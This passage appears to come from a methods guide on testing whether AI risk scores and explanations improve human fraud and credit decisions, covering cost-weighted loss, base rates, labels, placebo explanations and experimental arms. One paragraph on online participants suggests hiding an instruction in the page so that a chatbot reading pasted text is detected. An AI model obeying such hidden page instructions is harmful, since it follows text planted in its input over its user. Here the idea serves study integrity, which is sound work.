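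The benchmark is harder to estimate for real payments than in the example, because with dozens of columns, hardly any two rows are the same. A program that looked up past outcomes for each exact combination of features would usually find only one payment, assign its outcome a probability of 100%, and report that perfect decisions were possible. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases, estimating the probabilities on one part of the data, and measuring performance on another. The performance of any good decision rule on new payments is a conservative estimate of the benchmark, since the ideal decision-maker would do at least as well.

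Analysts may also know things the database does not contain. To check, Guo and colleagues add people's decisions to the features. If the benchmark improves, the analysts have useful knowledge of their own, and the higher benchmark is the fair standard.

### Accuracy, error rates and probability judgments

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that accuracy is a special case of a cost-based measure in which both kinds of error cost the same. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. Accuracy is seldom the right measure for fraud or credit. In the invented example, approving everything and using the score ideally both give an accuracy of 85%, but the ideal use of the score cuts the loss almost in half.

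Every report should also include the true and false positive rates, because a reader can combine them with any base rate and costs. When one arm catches more frauds and the other raises fewer false alarms, the two rates alone do not show which arm is better.

If analysts state a probability of fraud, the experimenter can use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Fraud counts as 1 and a legitimate payment as 0, so lower scores are better. An analyst who says 30% scores 0.09 if the payment is legitimate and 0.49 if it is fraudulent. In the invented example, an analyst who answered 15% for every payment would average 0.128, and one who gave the true share of fraud for each risk-score group would average 0.096.

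Flores and colleagues restate an old result that the Brier score equals the average loss of someone who acts on the stated probabilities, taken over every possible ratio between the costs of misses and false alarms. This is useful when the costs are unknown, but many of those ratios are unrealistic for any given business, so Flores and colleagues propose a version that averages only over plausible ones. For example, a merchant who believes that a missed fraud costs between two and ten times as much as a false alarm would consider only decision thresholds between 9% and 33%.

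More accurate probability estimates don't always lead to better decisions. If an analyst's estimates for a group of fraudulent payments rise from 60% to 80%, the Brier score improves, but the decisions stay the same because the merchant's costs already justified declining those payments at 60%. An experiment on decisions therefore needs a cost-weighted loss as its main measure, with the Brier score as a supplement.

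### Percent dollar regret

Percent dollar regret, the main measure in the second fraud experiment, is a cost-weighted loss. It divides the losses from wrong decisions by the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in. For payments with amounts v:

Percent dollar regret = (0.8 × total v of false positives + 3 × total v of false negatives) / (4 × total v of legitimate payments)

The denominator counts a legitimate payment at four times its amount, which is reasonable if satisfied customers buy again. Declining such a payment then loses a fifth of the customer's value, since some customers retry the payment or return later.

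Amarasinghe and colleagues give the weight for a false negative (a missed fraud) as −3. In a sum of losses, a negative weight would mean that each missed fraud reduces the regret, and the score arm's regret would be about −4%. The published figure of 8.9% makes sense only if each missed fraud adds 3 to the loss.

If all payments have the same value, the amounts cancel out and the error rates are enough to calculate regret. The 38 missed frauds and 51 false alarms in the score arm cost 3 × 38 + 0.8 × 51 = 154.8 payment values. Possible revenue from the 425 legitimate payments is 4 × 425 = 1,700, so the regret is 154.8 / 1,700 = 9.1%.

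Approving all 500 payments would miss all 75 frauds and lose 225 payment values, or 13.2% of possible revenue. This would still be 85% accurate, which is higher than any of the seven arms. At the score arm's error rates, reviewing the payments saves about 4 points of possible revenue compared with approving them all, or 14 dollars for every 100-dollar payment. Declining everything would be worse than either option, with a regret of 20%. A merchant who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the analysts did more harm than good.

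Real payments differ in size, which can change how the arms rank on regret. If all payments had equal value, the LIME arm's error rates would give a regret of 9.7%, the second lowest of the seven arms. The published figure, which uses the real amounts, is 11.6%, the highest. The analysts in that arm probably made their errors on larger payments. The explanations may have caused this, but with only about 46 missed frauds, a few large ones could also account for it. An experimenter should report the result with both real amounts and equal values to show how much it depends on a few large payments.

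### How the cost ratio changes the ranking

The weights of 0.8 and 3 are one merchant's estimates. The next table applies other ratios to the error rates from the second experiment, for 1,000 payments of equal value, of which 15% are fraudulent. The unit is the cost of one false alarm.

| Cost of a missed fraud | Data only | Data and score | With LIME | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 236 | 178 | 160 | **150** |
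| 2 false alarms | 313 | 254 | **252** | 300 |
| 3.75 false alarms (the merchant's ratio) | 448 | **387** | 413 | 563 |
| 10 false alarms | 929 | **862** | 988 | 1,500 |

As missed frauds are given more weight relative to false alarms, the lowest loss, in bold, moves from approving everything to LIME and then to the score alone. Analysts with LIME missed about 16 more frauds and raised 34 fewer false alarms per 1,000 payments than analysts with the score alone, so LIME has the lower loss only if a missed fraud counts for less than about 2.1 false alarms. The score arm has a lower loss than the data-only arm at every ratio, because analysts with the score caught slightly more frauds and raised fewer false alarms.

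These comparisons use point estimates, so some of the gaps could be due to chance. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a way to test the whole range of ratios. For each ratio, the researcher tests whether people with AI have a lower expected loss than people without it, then tests the reverse. This sorts the ratios into those where the AI clearly helps, those where it clearly harms, and those where the data are inconclusive. A second merchant with different costs would find this more useful than a single p-value. The experimenter still has to name the main ratio in advance, because otherwise they could choose the one that favours their preferred arm.

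### Escalation and time

The researchers in the second fraud experiment counted escalated payments as correct, so these payments added nothing to percent dollar regret. By that measure alone, an analyst who escalated all 500 payments would have a perfect score.

The effect on the published results may be large. Analysts with only the data escalated about 30 of 500 payments. If all of these were frauds that they would otherwise have approved, their regret without the senior colleague would have been 15.7% instead of 10.5% at equal values, which is worse than approving everything. Analysts with the score escalated 11, and their regret in the same worst case would have been 11.0%. We can therefore conclude that analysts with the score beat the approve-everything rule by their own judgment, but we cannot conclude this for analysts with only the data. Asking analysts for a provisional decision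 before each escalation would settle the question and require one extra click.

Escalation also needs a price. Suppose a senior colleague takes ten minutes, costs 60 dollars an hour and is always right, so each escalation costs 10 dollars. For the 480-dollar phone order, escalating has a lower expected loss than approving if the probability of fraud is above 0.7%, and a lower expected loss than declining if the probability is below about 97%. Under these assumptions, nearly every payment of that size should go to the senior colleague. No merchant could work like that, because senior colleagues have limited time and make mistakes.

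A limit on the number of escalations is closer to how such teams operate. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024) simulate fraud reviews in which a system distributes cases among nine artificial analysts to minimise the cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload. An experimenter could similarly allow, say, three escalations per 100 payments in every arm. Analysts would then have to save escalations for cases where a second opinion would help most, and no arm could look better just because people in it asked for more help.

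The analyst's time and the senior colleague's time belong in separate columns, because escalations distorted the average times in the second fraud experiment. Participants also need to know whether speed affects their score. If researchers ask only for correct decisions but later reward fast ones, careful analysts lose points even though they followed the instructions.

The money value of speed depends on what happens to payments that nobody reviews. In the second experiment, analysts took about 44 seconds per payment with the data and 38 with the score, so in a seven-hour day they could review 573 and 663 payments, respectively. If the merchant would otherwise approve the extra 90 without review, and each review of a 100-dollar payment saves 14 dollars, using the score saves the merchant about 1,260 dollars more a day. If the analysts already clear the queue, the score saves less than an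 hour of work a day, or about 29 dollars at a wage of 30 dollars an hour.

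## Choosing cases, true labels and participants

A risk score can help analysts with one set of payments and make no difference with another, so an experimenter needs cases that resemble the analysts' real work. The experimenter also has to know which cases were fraudulent. The choice of participants determines whether the results apply to professional analysts.

### The review band or the full range

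At the merchant in the fraud experiments, automatic rules settle about 85% of payments. Suppose an experimenter sampled from all payments, and analysts judged 90% of the clear cases correctly with the data alone and 98% with the score, while the score made no difference in the review band. Overall accuracy would rise by about 7 points, although the score would be useless for the payments that analysts review.

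The best source of cases is the analysts' own queue, which may not match the score range exactly. Amarasinghe and colleagues note that the merchant's rules also sent analysts some payments outside that range, which made up 6.2% of the payments in their dataset. A wider range makes sense if the merchant is considering moving the thresholds. For example, the experimenter has to include some payments that score between 450 and 500 to find out whether analysts should review those too.

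Chance can make one arm's cases harder than another's. In the second fraud experiment, each arm had its own 500 payments. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the merchant's model, deciding alone, would have lost 10.2% of revenue on the TreeInterpreter arm's payments and 16.4% on the LIME arm's. The explanations cannot have caused this gap, because the model does not use them. The analysts' high loss with LIME may therefore be partly due to harder or more expensive payments. An experimenter can prevent this by using the same payments in every arm and showing each payment to different analysts in each arm, so that nobody reviews it twice.

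### Balanced samples and the 2021 results

At a base rate of 15%, an arm with 500 payments contains 75 frauds. A balanced sample of the same size contains 250, so it gives a more precise estimate of the true positive rate. If analysts catch half the frauds and wrongly decline 12% of honest payments, a balanced sample of 500 payments estimates the merchant's cost-weighted loss about as precisely as 1,000 payments at the base rate.

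The experimenter then has to reweight the results. To represent a 15% base rate, each fraud in a balanced sample counts as 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3 of a payment, and each honest payment as 0.85 / 0.5 = 1.7. For accuracy, this amounts to the following formula, where b is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate:

Accuracy = b × TPR + (1 − b) × (1 − FPR)

For the data-only arm of the first fraud experiment, this gives 0.15 × 0.359 + 0.85 × 0.843 = 77.0%. The last column of the table applies the merchant's cost ratio to 1,000 payments of equal value, with the cost of one false alarm as the unit.

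| First experiment | Published accuracy (about 50% fraud) | Accuracy at 15% fraud | Loss at 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 495 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 588 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 496 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 526 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 490 |

One of the main conclusions of Jesus and colleagues was that analysts were most accurate with the data alone. But with the same error rates at the natural base rate of fraud, the data-only arm drops from first place to fourth, behind all three explanation arms. It ranks first only if more than about 44% of payments are fraudulent.

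The ranking changes because the analysts declined fewer payments when they had explanations. A standard measure, d′, shows how well people tell two kinds of case apart, regardless of how willing they are to decline. It equals z(TPR) − z(FPR), where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. In the first experiment, d′ was 0.64 with the data alone, 0.67 with LIME and 0.68 with SHAP, so the analysts distinguished fraud from honest payments about equally well in all three arms. Declining less often improves accuracy when fraud is rare, because it avoids false alarms, but it lets more frauds through. The three arms had almost the same cost.

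Both rankings are uncertain. At 15% fraud, the explanation arms lead the data-only arm by 1 to 3.5 points, with standard errors of about 4 points.

### Why error rates may change with the base rate

This calculation assumes that the analysts would have had the same true and false positive rates if only 15% of the payments had been fraudulent. Research on visual search gives reason to doubt this. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

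*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one (by 1.8 standard deviations on average), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in reluctance, so the average may be too high. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices.

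A shift like this could affect the fraud results. Suppose a lower base rate raised the data-only analysts' threshold for declining by 0.3 standard deviations, with d′ unchanged. They would catch 25% of frauds instead of 36%, and their false positive rate would fall from 16% to 10%. Their accuracy at 15% fraud would be about 81%, slightly above the reweighted figures for the explanation arms.

Whether the shift occurs seems to depend on what people know about the base rate. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to identify cancerous blood cells without telling them how common these were. When the share of cancerous cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became more cautious about calling cells cancerous if they received feedback after each answer. Without feedback, they changed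 little or not at all. Novices who had feedback first stayed cautious in a later round without it, even when half the cells were cancerous. Fraud analysts, who are used to mostly honest payments, may likewise keep their usual habits in a balanced sample without feedback. If so, reweighting would be fairly safe.

The second fraud experiment offers a rough check, because 15% of its payments were fraudulent. Reweighting the first experiment's results to that rate predicts 77.0% accuracy with the data alone, and the analysts achieved 76.6%. Accuracy was about 2.5 points above the predictions in the explanation arms and 10 points above with the score alone. The close match in the data-only arm is partly luck, since the true and false positive rates were both higher than in the first experiment, and these increases have opposite effects on accuracy. The second experiment also added an option to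 escalate, which changed the task, so the comparison cannot settle whether the base rate affected the analysts' behaviour.

If oversampling makes half the cases fraudulent, telling participants this gives them a fair chance of deciding well, but they may decline more often than they would at work, and reweighting cannot correct for that. They may keep their normal habits if they aren't told, but then it would be unfair to blame them for approving too many cases. Using the natural base rate avoids this problem and is the better choice for the main experiment, even though it requires more cases.

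Practice cases need the natural base rate too. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran an experiment on an online platform where people label medical images, and gave feedback on only some of the images. When they raised the share of cancerous cells among the feedback images from 20% to 50%, people missed a smaller share of the cancerous cells among the other images, where cancerous cells still made up 20%.

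### How often the model is wrong

To study how people respond to a model's mistakes, researchers sometimes add cases that the model gets wrong. This can change the apparent value of an explanation. Suppose participants follow a model's yes-or-no recommendation 80% of the time without an explanation and 90% of the time with one, whether the recommendation is right or wrong.

| Share of cases on which the model is wrong | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
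|---|---|---|
| 15% | 71% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 44% | 42% |

The explanation has the same effect on behaviour in every row, but it appears helpful in the first, useless in the second and harmful in the third. An experimenter who oversamples the model's errors should report results separately for cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, then weight them by how often each occurs at work.

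The kind of error also matters. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 online participants decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the advice came from a model trained on balanced data and the other from a model trained on too many dengue cases. Participants were worse at judging when to rely on the second model. Test cases should therefore reproduce both the total number of errors the model makes in use and the mix of misses and false alarms.

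### Outcomes that nobody observed

A merchant that declines a payment usually never finds out whether it was fraudulent. This is the selective labels problem, and lenders have it too. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes a microlending company that had repayment records for the applicants its loan officers approved, but none for those they refused. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers have found that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate how accurate and fair a credit model is for all applicants.

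The fraud rates show how much this can distort a sample. Suppose analysts review 1,000 payments, 150 of them fraudulent, with the error rates of the score arm in the second experiment. They approve 824, of which 76 are fraudulent. An experimenter who uses only these payments gets a base rate of 9% instead of 15%, and analysts have already missed every fraud in the sample. Treating all declined payments as frauds would be no better, because 102 of the 176 were honest and participants would be scored as correct for repeating earlier false alarms.

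The merchant can instead approve a random sample of payments without review and wait for the outcomes. By the merchant's estimated costs, this loses about $14 more per $100 payment than normal review, or about $7,000 for 500 payments. This is expensive, but the experimenter can use the cases in every arm.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* proposes another solution, a live trial that gives people AI advice on a random selection of real cases. The merchant still cannot see what would have happened to declined payments, but it can measure the difference between the arms with and without advice. In this invented example, each arm has 1,000 payments of equal value and the same unknown number of frauds, T.

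| | Without score | With score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined payments | 200 | 180 | −20 |
| Missed frauds | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| Caught frauds | T − 80 | T − 70 | +10 |
| False alarms | 280 − T | 250 − T | −30 |

The merchant can observe only the first two rows, but T cancels out of the differences because random assignment makes it equal in the two arms, apart from chance. With the score, the loss falls by 3 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 54 payment values. D'Amour points out that the method also requires each case's outcome to depend only on the decision about that case, not on how the analyst reached it or on decisions about other cases. Fraudsters who discover a weakness and return to exploit it would violate the last condition.

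This method is less useful for studying confidence. To measure calibration, the experimenter has to know which individual decisions were correct, and in a live trial they can know this only for approved payments.

Past records without random assignment are harder to use because analysts may have acted on unrecorded information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible results for such records. An exact estimate requires assuming that, among cases with the same recorded features, the missing outcomes are like the observed ones.

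### Late and wrong labels

Even for approved payments, it takes time to learn which were fraudulent. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that, in one real system, only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Merchants often depend on chargebacks, in which a cardholder disputes a payment, to identify fraud. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) puts the usual delay at nearly a month. It also reports that some cardholders never notice a fraud, while others dispute payments for reasons unrelated to fraud.

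An experimenter who samples last week's payments will count many frauds as honest because they have not yet been reported. Waiting several months gives more reliable labels, but fraudsters may have changed their methods by then. A sensible compromise is to choose the newest period for which the number of reported frauds has stopped rising.

Wrong labels can make people look overconfident. Suppose analysts are 95% sure and are right 95% of the time, but 5% of the labels are wrong. Their answers will match the labels in only 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of cases. If label errors are equally common in every arm, they also shrink any measured difference in accuracy between arms by a tenth.

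Asking several people to label each case does not always make the labels more accurate. In one of the student experiments that Epping and colleagues analysed, only 10% of the cells were cancerous and individuals missed 51.1% of them. When Epping and colleagues took the majority answer of seven people, the miss rate rose. If each person is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is less than p whenever p is below one half. Labels made from earlier analysts' decisions could have the same fault, because analysts who expect little fraud may all overlook the same cases.

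### Keeping training data out of the test

A model is fitted to the outcomes of its training cases, so its scores may be much better for those cases than for new ones. If a model is right on 95% of its training cases and 80% of new cases, an experiment that uses training cases will greatly exaggerate how much analysts gain from following it. Jesus and colleagues avoided this by taking their test payments from the period when the model was already in use.

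The experimenter should put all payments from a card in either the training data or the test data, and take the test cases from a later period. Payments from one card can be closely related. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* found that about 78% of defrauded accounts had two more transactions within a day of the first fraud. A random split of the rows could put one of these in the training data and another in the test data, and the model may then score the test payment using patterns specific to that card.

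The screen can also reveal the answer. A field such as "account status" may read "closed for fraud" if it was updated after the payment. Participants should see each record as it was when the original analyst had to decide.

### Professionals, trained lay people and crowd workers

Different participants suit different questions.

| Participants | Questions they can answer | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
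| Professional analysts | Does this score or explanation improve decisions in this job? | There are often too few to show how much analysts differ |
| Trained lay people | Can people understand the display, and does a design choice change their behaviour? | They lack the knowledge needed to challenge an explanation |
| Crowd workers | Do two displays differ slightly in their effect on a simple task? | Skill and effort vary, and the experimenter cannot easily see who is answering |

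Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that only professionals provide a realistic baseline for a system to beat. An explanation that helps students may contain only what professionals already know. Explanations could also help professionals more than students, because professionals can recognise when the highlighted features make no sense.

Professionals may still behave differently in an experiment than at work. In an interview after the second fraud experiment, one analyst said it was less stressful than normal work because there were fewer payments to review in the time available. Some analysts also seem to have checked the explanations against the data more carefully than they would have at work, which may account for part of the extra time. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest reminding analysts to treat the cases like any others and to pursue their usual targets.

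Experience with AI may matter as well as professional experience. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compares 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool with 78 who had. AI advice lowered accuracy by 12 points in the first group and by 9 in the second. With selective prediction, in which the AI withholds some of its predictions, the first group recovered only 3 points and the second recovered the full 9. Experience was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may be responsible, but experimenters should still record how long each analyst has worked with a score.

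Results from lay people are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. In the blood-cell experiments, professionals and novices both became more cautious when cancerous cells were rare and participants received feedback, but the professionals changed less. Before testing their novices, Lyu and colleagues trained them with feedback on easy images and then on harder ones, each time until they had answered at least 16 of the last 20 practice cases correctly. A similar rule in a fraud experiment would help exclude people who have not understood the task.

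Von Felten and colleagues studied a symptom checker meant for people without medical training, so an online panel was a reasonable choice. A panel would be a poor choice for a bank that wants to know whether its own credit officers will benefit.

### Simulated users and language-model judges

Because professionals are scarce, some researchers first test explanations on software. Martin and colleagues did this for the second fraud experiment. They trained a separate model for each type of explanation to predict whether a payment was fraudulent, using the payment data, the score and the explanation. Each model learned from 1,000 payments and then classified another 500. For comparison, they trained one without explanations.

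| Share of revenue lost | Simulated users | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| With SHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| With LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% |

As with the analysts, no explanation significantly improved the simulated users' results. Martin and colleagues see this agreement as early evidence that simulations can help select explanations before a study with people. The evidence is weak because the estimates are so imprecise that the experiments could easily have missed real differences. For example, the 90% confidence interval for the simulation without explanations runs from 4.7% to 12.7%.

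The simulation also cannot detect the most likely benefit of an explanation, which is helping an analyst notice an important field, because its models measure only how much predictive information the display contains. The simulated users also made different decisions from the analysts, and their outputs predicted an analyst's choice on a particular payment no better than the original risk score did.

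Lukassen and colleagues used language models instead of people as participants. They collected 2,730 answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and found that written explanations did not make the models' judgments of electricity forecasts more accurate. On one of the five tasks, explanations made the judgments less accurate. When the researchers had corrupted the data behind a forecast, the models recognised it as unreliable 30% of the time without an explanation and 15% of the time with one.

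To test whether the content of the text mattered, the researchers sometimes supplied a placebo, an explanation written for a different forecast. Accuracy was 45.0% without text, 47.9% with the real explanation and 45.8% with the placebo, and these differences were not significant. Mean confidence was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90, respectively. The increase was significant with the real explanation (p = 0.002) and just short of significance with the placebo (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence regardless of its content. In their other experiments, adding an explanation to the same underlying data never significantly changed confidence, so those results give the conclusion little support.

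Neither method measures human confidence. The simulated users were trained on the true outcomes of payments, with no data on how sure analysts had felt. The language models gave confidence ratings, but these show how a model responds to a prompt. They may not move in the same direction as the ratings of an analyst who is tired, knows the customers and has to answer for mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues describe their results as analogues of human behaviour and call for studies with people.

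### Online participants who use AI tools

Online participants can also use language models without the researcher's knowledge, either by pasting a case into a chatbot and copying its answer or by letting an AI agent complete the whole session. The judges in the electricity study read tables and returned a decision with a confidence rating, and many online experiments ask participants to do only that.

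Such answers can hide the effect of a score. Suppose participants who don't use a chatbot are 60% accurate with the data alone and 66% accurate with the score. If a quarter of the people in each arm use a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, average accuracy becomes 65% and 69.5%, and the measured benefit falls from 6 points to 4.5.

The damage to confidence data could be even greater. On the corrupted forecasts without explanations, the language models were right 30% of the time, with a mean confidence of 3.82. Their mean confidence was barely higher on normal forecasts, at 3.98, though they were right 95% of the time. A few participants who submitted answers like these could make the whole panel look badly calibrated.

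Ordinary attention checks offer little protection against participants who use AI, because a language model can follow an instruction to choose a particular answer. Experimenters can log copying, pasting and changes of browser window, and look for response times that hardly vary between easy and hard cases. They can also hide an instruction in the page that a chatbot will read if a participant pastes in the text. None of these methods detects a participant who photographs the screen with a phone. It also helps to ask participants at the end whether they used AI, and to promise payment whatever they answer.

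Supervision is more reliable. Lyu and colleagues ran their novice experiment online, with an experimenter monitoring participants by video call. Supervising hundreds of people this way is expensive, but an experimenter could supervise a random subset and check whether the others perform suspiciously better. Researchers have to fix the exclusion rules in advance and use the same rules in every arm. Participants without a score have more reason to look for help elsewhere, so a rule chosen after the results are known could remove more people from one arm than from another.

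## Choosing the arms and the order of information

After finding cases with reliable labels and people to judge them, the experimenter chooses what each person sees and when. The arms determine which effects the experiment can separate. If the order is poorly chosen, practice, fatigue or an analyst's own earlier answer could be mistaken for an effect of the score or the explanation.

### What each arm can show

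| Arm | What the analyst sees | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | The order data | – | Starting point for the other arms |
| Score | Data and score | Data only | Effect of the score |
| Score plus explanation | Data, score and feature attribution | Score | Effect of adding the explanation |
| Placebo explanation | Data, score and a similar display without useful content | Score | Effect of having something extra to read |
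| | | Score plus explanation | Effect of the real content |
| Explanation without score | Data and feature attribution | Data only | Effect of the explanation alone, if it does not reveal the score |

The score arm separates the two effects that a comparison of an explained score with no model at all would mix. Let D, S and E be the results with data only, with the score, and with the score plus explanation. Then:

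E − D = (S − D) + (E − S)

Without the score arm, the experimenter observes only the left side and cannot credit the explanation with any of it.

Leaving out the score arm can also hide an effect on confidence. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues on income and reoffending data, people with only the AI's prediction were significantly more confident than people without AI (p < 0.03), but no other pair of groups differed significantly. Comparing only the no-AI and explanation groups would have missed this effect.

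In other cases, an experiment without a score arm would exaggerate an explanation's effect on confidence. In one task, Lukassen and colleagues asked language models to judge how far off an electricity forecast was. The models' mean confidence was 3.33 with the input data and the forecast, 3.81 when they also had SHAP values and error statistics, and 3.92 with a written explanation as well. The written explanation accounted for only 0.11 of the total 0.59 increase, and that 0.11 was not significant (p = 0.62).

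*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most experiments on explanations use a baseline with no explanation. Such a baseline is sound only if it still shows analysts the risk score.

### Explanations without the score

A merchant may want to know whether an explanation could replace the score, for example because analysts defer too readily to a number. An arm with the explanation but no score tests this and shows whether the benefits of the two overlap. Suppose accuracy is 76% with the data alone, 80% when the score is added, 79% when the explanation is added and 81% when both are added. The explanation then adds 3 points for analysts without a score but only 1 point for those who have one.

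An attribution usually reveals the score. For the phone order, anyone who adds the contributions to the base value of 310 gets 560. Even without numbers, a screen with long red bars and short green ones suggests a high score. Lukassen and colleagues left out arms of this kind because their written explanations described the figures that the arms would have withheld.

An experimenter could list the important features without their size or direction. But this is a different explanation, so the experiment would also need an arm that shows the same list with the score. If there are too few participants for five arms, this is usually the one to drop.

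### Building a placebo explanation

An extra panel could affect decisions just by making analysts slow down and look again. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested this in an image task by giving one group highlights that contained no information about the model. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) criticises the common practice of using no explanation as the only baseline.

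The fraud researchers used random features and irrelevant facts as placebos. Lukassen and colleagues used explanations from other cases, which keeps the style and length realistic. Swapping explanations is harder with payment data, because an analyst will notice if the explanation mentions a mismatched shipping address when the addresses match.

Another option is to keep the features and shuffle their contributions. For the phones, it might look like this:

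| Feature | Real explanation | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping address differs from billing address | +120 | +70 |
| Card new to the account | +95 | −60 |
| Order value of 480 dollars | +70 | +120 |
| Internet connection in the billing country | −60 | −45 |
| Account three years old | −45 | +95 |
| Total of the five | +180 | +180 |

Both versions have the same layout, length and total, and differ only in which contribution is shown for each feature. An experienced analyst may still find it odd that a three-year-old account counts towards fraud.

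Unlike a sugar pill, a placebo explanation can do harm. An analyst who believes the shuffled version may wrongly treat the new card as reassuring. The experimenter therefore needs the score arm as well, to tell these results apart:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The real explanation beats the placebo and the score alone, which are equal | The content helps |
| The real explanation and the placebo are equal, and both beat the score alone | Any extra display helps, perhaps because people take more care |
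| The real explanation and the score alone are equal, and both beat the placebo | The placebo misled people, and the explanation did not help |

An experiment with only a real and a placebo explanation would find the real one better in both the top and bottom rows.

The experimenter has to make these comparisons separately for performance and confidence. In the second fraud experiment, for example, analysts were less confident with placebos but performed about as well. Lower confidence with a placebo may mean that analysts value the content of real explanations, or that they recognised the placebo as nonsense and began to doubt the whole system. It helps to ask them at the end whether any explanations seemed wrong.

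A placebo arm cannot show whether the real explanation describes the model correctly, because a plausible but false explanation might also make people more confident than a random one. A placebo arm also does not remove the effect of believing that an AI is helping, because people in both arms believe this. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) tested for such an effect by telling people that an AI was adapting word puzzles to them, although the difficulty stayed the same. The instructions should describe the system in the same words in every arm that has a score.

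Placebo explanations are suitable only for past cases, where a misled analyst cannot harm a real customer. Participants should learn afterwards that some of the explanations were false.

### Keeping the displays comparable

An explanation panel may push the order data further down the screen and cause analysts to miss a field, so every field should stay in the same place in all arms. In the score arm, a plain list of six features and their values can fill the space used for the explanation. The list should contain the same six features for every payment, because showing the six that SHAP ranked highest for each payment would give the score arm part of the explanation.

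Explanations should also be about the same length. Lukassen and colleagues limited theirs to six bullet points and 200 words. Attributions only need the same number of rows in the real and placebo versions.

Reading time is harder to equalise. The experimenter can disable the decision buttons for, say, the first 45 seconds in every arm. But then analysts with only the score have to spend longer than they would at work, and the experiment can no longer measure speed. The main experiment should let analysts take as long as they want and report the time as a result. If the explanation helps, a second experiment with fixed reading times can test whether the extra reading time was the reason.

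Comparing only decisions that happened to take equally long is a poor way to control for decision time. If the explanation adds ten seconds to every case, a case decided in 40 seconds with the explanation is probably easier than one decided in 40 seconds without it.

Experimenters can also check whether people read the explanation. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants predicted facts about people from their profiles and had to select the features the AI had highlighted before giving their final answer. This check makes participants read more carefully than they might at work. The placebo arm needs the same check, and the score arm needs a similar one about the data.

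### Three ways to arrange the arms

| | Different people in each arm | Same people in all arms | Staged reveal on one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Lowest, because people differ in skill and in how they use a confidence scale | Higher, because each person is compared with themselves | Often highest, because both the person and the case stay the same |
| Carry-over | None between arms | Knowledge and habits pass from one arm to the next | Each answer builds on the one before |
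| Anchoring on a first answer | None | None, if each case appears only once | Likely |
| Demand effects (people act as they think the researcher wants) | Least likely | More likely, because people notice what changes | Most likely, because the change is visible on every case |

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of experiments on explanations, found that about 30% of the experiments put the same people in all arms. These generally had fewer participants than experiments with separate groups.

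### Different people in each arm

Alufaisan and colleagues assigned 50 online workers to each of six groups, one for each combination of two datasets and three arms. Each person judged 10 practice cases and 50 test cases, rated their confidence after each decision, and then learned whether they had been right.

In the group that judged reoffending without AI, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was 9.2 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.8 points over 50 cases, and real differences between people account for the rest. With 50 people in each group, the difference in mean accuracy between two such groups has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the experiment could easily miss a benefit of 3 points.

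Each participant received a different random sample of cases, so the AI's accuracy varied between participants, with a standard deviation of about 4 to 5 points. Participants whose AI was more accurate made better decisions themselves. Giving everyone the same cases would have removed this source of noise.

Cohen and colleagues also ran two experiments with separate groups, using puzzles rather than tabular data. In one, 100 students each attempted ten visual puzzles. Accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% in the four groups that saw the AI's answer. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probabilities made no significant difference.

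In the other, 80 students answered ten questions from a law school admission test. Those who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for those who also saw an explanation written by a language model. The gain was large and significant, and put them above the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Accuracy was 55.5% with explanations written by human experts.

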